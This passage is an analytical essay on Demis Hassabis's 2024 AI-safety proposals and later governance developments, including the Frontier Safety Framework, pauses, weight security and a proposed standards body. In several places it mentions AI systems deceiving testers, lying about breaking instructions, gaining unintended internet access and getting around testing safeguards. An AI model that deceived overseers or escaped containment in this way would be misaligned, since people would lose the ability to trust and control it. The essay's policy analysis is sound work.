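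The last proposal was for systems to explain themselves. Hassabis said he could not come up with the moves of former world chess champions Garry Kasparov or Magnus Carlsen, but he could understand a move if they explained it afterwards. A more capable system might do the same for people, and in mathematics it might supply a proof. When he repeated the analogy to Fridman in 2025, Fridman asked whether even experts might at first dismiss a brilliant move as a mistake. Hassabis agreed, but said that in a game the result eventually shows whether the move was good.

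The analogy works well for chess because a listener can check Carlsen's explanation against the board and has no reason to think he is lying. A plausible explanation of a million lines of code is much harder to check, and it may not give the real reason the code was written that way. Current systems come closest to giving such an explanation when they write out their reasoning before answering, but that reasoning does not always show how they reached the answer.

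The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the interview soon after its release, thought these ideas were useful but did not amount to a plan. He found that disappointing because Hassabis had been thinking about the problem for more than 14 years. He also objected to treating each danger as a loophole to fix, since this works only for failures someone has foreseen.

The best available reply comes from Hassabis's conversation at Stanford, where he said that leading scientists definitely would not agree on a short list of the checks AI needs, because the science is not settled. Given that uncertainty, it makes sense to develop several partial methods. If three independent checks each miss one dangerous system in ten, together they miss only one in 1,000. But a system that can deceive its testers might get past all three in the same way, and three checks would then be little better than one. Hassabis's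 emphasis on deception therefore gives his list more structure than Mowshowitz allowed. The list still is not a plan. Nobody has one because the science is unsettled, but that does not show that it is safe to keep building. Hassabis himself said at Stanford that progress was running ahead of understanding.

### Pausing, fixing and publishing the rules

Patel asked what would have to be true before Hassabis felt comfortable continuing to develop a model that might set off an intelligence explosion. Hassabis could not yet say what to check, but he could imagine pausing the training of Gemini 2 if it showed a very unexpected capability, or if it did something its developers had explicitly told it not to do and then lied about it. He said one would "ideally pause" and find out why before continuing. "Ideally" suggests an intention rather than a commitment, and he did not say who would decide.

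Hassabis was firmer about when to release a model. Patel posed a hypothetical in which tests showed that a new model could help an ordinary person build a biological weapon capable of causing a pandemic. Hassabis said Google DeepMind would have to fix that before releasing the model generally. It might give the model different written principles, add guardrails, train it further on human feedback or remove some of the training data. Removing data can keep a model from learning something dangerous, while guardrails are meant to block access to knowledge that remains in the weights.

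Patel also asked whether Google DeepMind would publish rules linking specific capabilities to specific safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done. Hassabis said it already had such rules internally and would talk about them publicly during the year. Less than three months later, in May 2024, the laboratory published its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The first version covered autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. It provided for new tests each time effective computing power grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. If a model came close to a critical level before the safeguards were ready, the laboratory could pause development or release, but it could instead adopt additional protocols.

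Later versions came closer to the worries raised in the interview. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added the risk that models might deceive their overseers, and proposed automatically monitoring the models' written reasoning as a first safeguard. In September 2025 it added the risk of harmful manipulation of people. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, since such models could be dangerous before public release.

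A dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how hard it is for outsiders to check whether a company follows its own rules. Google released the model in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's limits and test results. It called the release experimental and published a short card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments, including public reporting, that it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. The complaint was about disclosure and did not establish that the model was dangerous. But people were already using the model when the card appeared, so calling it experimental is a poor excuse for the delay.

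OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

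This is close to the scenario Hassabis had described, in which an unexpected event during research leads to a halt. It is good evidence that a leading company can stop during a race, even though, as Hassabis said at Stanford, taking more time over safety gives an advantage to rivals who do not. But the pause lasted only 11 days, and the measures OpenAI described mainly strengthen containment and speed up halts. Hassabis's condition for continuing was to understand why the model had behaved as it did, which could take much longer. In July 2026 he proposed that companies should be ready to slow down together.

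## Securing the models and governing them internationally

A company achieves little by pausing or withholding a model if someone else has a copy. Whoever steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer cannot take the copy back. Copying a model also takes far fewer resources than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same theft would take about six months.

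### Guarding the weights

Hassabis told Patel that Google DeepMind had two layers of protection. The outer layer was Google's firewall and cloud security, which he considered the best of any company. The inner layer was DeepMind's own protections within its code base. He was also thinking about secure data centres and special hardware, and within three to five years (2027 to 2029) he would want air gaps, which physically separate computers from outside networks. He thought every leading laboratory should do this, because rogue states have a strong incentive to steal model weights.

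An air gap works for a model that is in training or used only by researchers, but it can't work in the same way for a public model, which has to answer requests over the internet. In the same interview, Hassabis praised how quickly models can go into Google's products, but putting them there means keeping valuable weights on connected machines.

Patel was also worried about insiders. He guessed that dozens to hundreds of researchers could reach the weights, and asked about a strict process to stop any one person from taking them. Hassabis said that only people who needed access had it, but that a laboratory had to balance security against collaboration and speed. He also wanted academics and government institutes to test the models, though not necessarily with access to the weights. He thought the systems were only beginning to be at risk, and that laboratories would have to reconsider access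 as the systems became more capable. This was the weaker half of his answer, because a firewall does little to stop employees who already have access.

Before the interview, Google software engineer Linwei Ding had already uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He did this between about May 2022 and April 2023, while discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, just after Patel published the interview, with four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

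Ding took the designs of Google's AI supercomputers. The files described its custom chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and a network card that moves data between them. The department did not mention model weights in its account of the verdict. Somebody with the stolen designs would still have to build the machine and train a model on it, while somebody with stolen weights would need only enough computers to run them. Weights may be easier to guard, because they are stored in a few enormous files, and an unusual transfer of those should be easier to notice than a transfer of a few documents.

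A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, but not the theft counts, for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge then sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

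The employee in this case moved secret files out of Google's network for almost a year, sending them first to another Google service. This does not show that Google's weights were easy to steal in 2024, but it makes Hassabis's plan to look at access more closely once the systems were more powerful seem too relaxed.

### Giving the weights away

Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download them without having to steal them. Hassabis described Google DeepMind as a strong supporter of open science and cited AlphaFold and GraphCast, a weather prediction system. He considered general-purpose models different because people could use them for so many harmful purposes. He asked supporters of open release how they would stop individuals or rogue states from misusing these models. He said he did not know the answer and had not heard a compelling one.

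Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave perhaps the best answer in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), though they did not claim that anyone could stop every bad actor. They argued that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models and older tools such as web search. To estimate it, an analyst has to specify the threat, assess how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope, and then look for evidence that open models make it worse. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, withholding it prevents little harm and also denies it to researchers and small companies. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison, but that open models did add risk in some areas, such as fake sexual images of real people.

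This is a good reply to anyone who treats every possible misuse as a reason against release. But it depends on what models can do, so a conclusion about 2024 models may not apply to 2026 models. The baseline can also rise gradually. Suppose each of five successive open models raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points over the one before. Each release looks nearly harmless compared with the last, but together they add ten points. Because nobody can recall published weights, the developer also has to estimate what people will be able to do with the model years later, with better tools and further training.

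Google's own practice is a compromise. On 21 February 2024, a week before the interview appeared, it released the weights of the first Gemma models, which had about two billion and seven billion parameters, but it kept the much larger Gemini models closed. This fits the marginal-risk argument fairly well, since small models add less to what an attacker can already do. It does not settle how capable a model must be before a company should withhold its weights.

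### From a broad consensus to a Standards Body

Patel asked whether a private company would still control superhuman AI, and what its governance should look like "concretely." Hassabis called for many stakeholders to seek an international consensus, ideally at the United Nations, and praised the safety summit that Britain hosted in late 2023 for getting the discussion going.

Hassabis left out most of what Patel had asked for. He did not say who would decide if the stakeholders disagreed, whether anyone could block a model, or what would happen to a company that ignored the consensus. He also did not directly answer the question about private control.

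In July 2026 Hassabis published a much more specific plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed a US Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under federal supervision. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power.

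The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on them. A model that reached the threshold would count as "Frontier-class," regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open, and its developer would become a Frontier Lab. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish model cards, fund safety research, maintain strong cybersecurity and vet key staff. Vetting addresses the insider risk that Hassabis had treated lightly in 2024.

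At first, laboratories would voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers. For agents, which act on their own over many steps, they could also check for attempts to get around safeguards and signs of deception. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on matters involving national security.

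Hassabis wanted the body to update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. It would initially consult the laboratories when designing them, but would later write its own and keep them secret, because a laboratory that knows the tests can train its model to pass them without making it safer. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

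This largely answers Patel, but three gaps remain. Thirty days is a maximum, so a laboratory could comply with a much shorter review. Hassabis did not say who could order the slowdown or how serious the situation would have to be. Finally, the tests apply before release, but a laboratory can use a model for AI research without ever releasing it. Only the slowdown provision clearly covers such a model, although Hassabis named control of self-improving systems as a coming problem.

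The Standards Body would also have a narrower job than the collaboration Hassabis described in 2024. It would judge whether a model is safe enough to sell. He wrote that questions about economics, values and meaning should not be left to technologists alone, but he proposed no institution to answer them.

### The race between developers

The last worry Hassabis raised in the 2024 interview was "this huge rush," though he was taking part in it. He had told Patel earlier that Google would probably have by far the most computing power of any research laboratory that year. In the 2026 essay, he described a commercial and geopolitical race that left the field without the time and space to get safety right.

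A simple game shows why careful people may race anyway. Two laboratories each choose to be careful or to race, and the numbers measure how good the result is for the laboratory making the choice.

| | The other is careful | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 3 | 1 |
| It races | 4 | 2 |

Each laboratory does better by racing, which gets it 4 rather than 3 if the other is careful and 2 rather than 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they were careful. A penalty of 2 for racing makes care the better choice in both cases, because racing then yields only 2 or 0. A compulsory test works as such a penalty if it keeps careless developers out of a market they want. It has to apply to both laboratories, because an exempt one would still do best by racing.

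The numbers may be too pessimistic. If a laboratory thinks racing alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 2, it will prefer to be careful as long as the other is careful too. The two then mainly need a way to check on each other, and an inspector with no power to punish could be enough. How much enforcement a standards body needs therefore depends heavily on which game the companies are playing. Their leaders' public statements suggest the second game, but the leaders have a reason to sound careful in either case.

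### Rival plans and objections

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published plans within about five weeks of Hassabis's, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single body to set standards and certify that companies met them. They disagreed about how much power the US government should have.

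Altman and Amodei said more about international governance in September, when they spoke to the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and systems for reporting incidents quickly. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people could keep them safe. This is stricter than Hassabis's test before release, because it applies before the model exists. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models. Verification matters most between rivals, and Hassabis says little in his essay about how it would work across borders.

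The obvious objection to Hassabis's plan is that the companies would pay their own examiner. Hassabis replies that nobody else is likely to provide enough money and talent, and he would balance the companies' influence with independent board members and secret tests. These safeguards may not be enough if a company can stop paying after a bad result. In the plan's voluntary stage, a laboratory could leave, whereas FINRA can be fairly tough on brokerage firms because the law makes most of them join.

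It is also unclear why other countries should accept an American body. Hassabis argued that the United States had the economic and technical standing to take the first step, and hoped international standards would follow. Starting with one country is quicker than waiting for everyone to agree, but the first country to write the tests will probably shape them around its own interests, and others may then see them as a trade barrier.

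Foreign developers' incentive to submit their models for testing is access to American customers. That should be effective for a company that wants to sell subscriptions in the United States, but much less so for one that publishes its weights abroad and earns its money at home. The US government could forbid American cloud companies to host a model that had failed or skipped the tests, but it could not easily stop people from downloading it. Hassabis's plan therefore nominally covers open-weight models but does not fully answer the question he put to their supporters in 2024.

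### Washington steps back

The US government was already doing some testing of AI models when Hassabis wrote his essay. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department access to models before release, The Next Web reported. The arrangement was voluntary, and the office in charge had fewer than 200 staff and no statutory authority. Yet Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. In its blueprint for federal law (ARI (2026)), the group also counted three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks. If the group is right about the releases, the government was already blocking models without telling developers what tests they had to pass, which is a good argument for published tests of the kind Hassabis wanted.

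The federal version of his idea then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had drafted an executive order, but that it did not win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, adds that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also opposed the plan, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

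The three companies had already started talking about a standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

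The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. According to 李, its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or leave testing to the Commerce Department's office, which some of them thought had too few resources. They did not expect to include Meta and many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though a developer with a sufficiently capable model could be added later. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source ones.

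Like Hassabis, the companies took FINRA as their model, but they left out the federal supervision that gives FINRA much of its power. Stan noted that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers, and Bill Gates said that week that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Without a law, the authority cannot keep untested models out of the US market, which was the step in Hassabis's plan that would have changed the incentive to race. It could still help companies that want to be careful and need to know that their rivals are being careful too. A joint slowdown would be riskier without the government, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law.

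After the G7 summit in June 2026, which Hassabis, Altman and Amodei attended, Brookings had suggested that the G7 governments combine the two approaches by accepting the companies' offer of standards but making the standards enforceable.

### The United Nations and the missing powers

The discussion Hassabis wanted took place at the United Nations. On 21 September 2026 the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement warning that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing, which the companies' planned authority could not impose. They also wanted countries to share incident reports and raised the possibility of a UN-backed institution to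 oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

Two days later the Security Council met to discuss AI and international security. It heard from Altman, Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Bengio said that no country could contain the risks alone, and asked for a common definition of an AI incident, without which countries could hardly compare their reports. Stan reported that Altman told the Council OpenAI would slow down.

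The United States and China did not join the 21 countries' statement, as The Hague Insider noted in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so the signatories were largely asking for control over systems made elsewhere. They have some power because developers want access to the European Union's market, and a test required there could work much as Hassabis hoped a test in the United States would. But the signatories cannot inspect an unreleased model in California or Beijing unless the company or its government lets them.

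On 10 November the Dutch government published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is close to what Hassabis had told Patel. It also describes the adoption of reliable AI as an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress, and aims to lay the foundations for adopting it safely.
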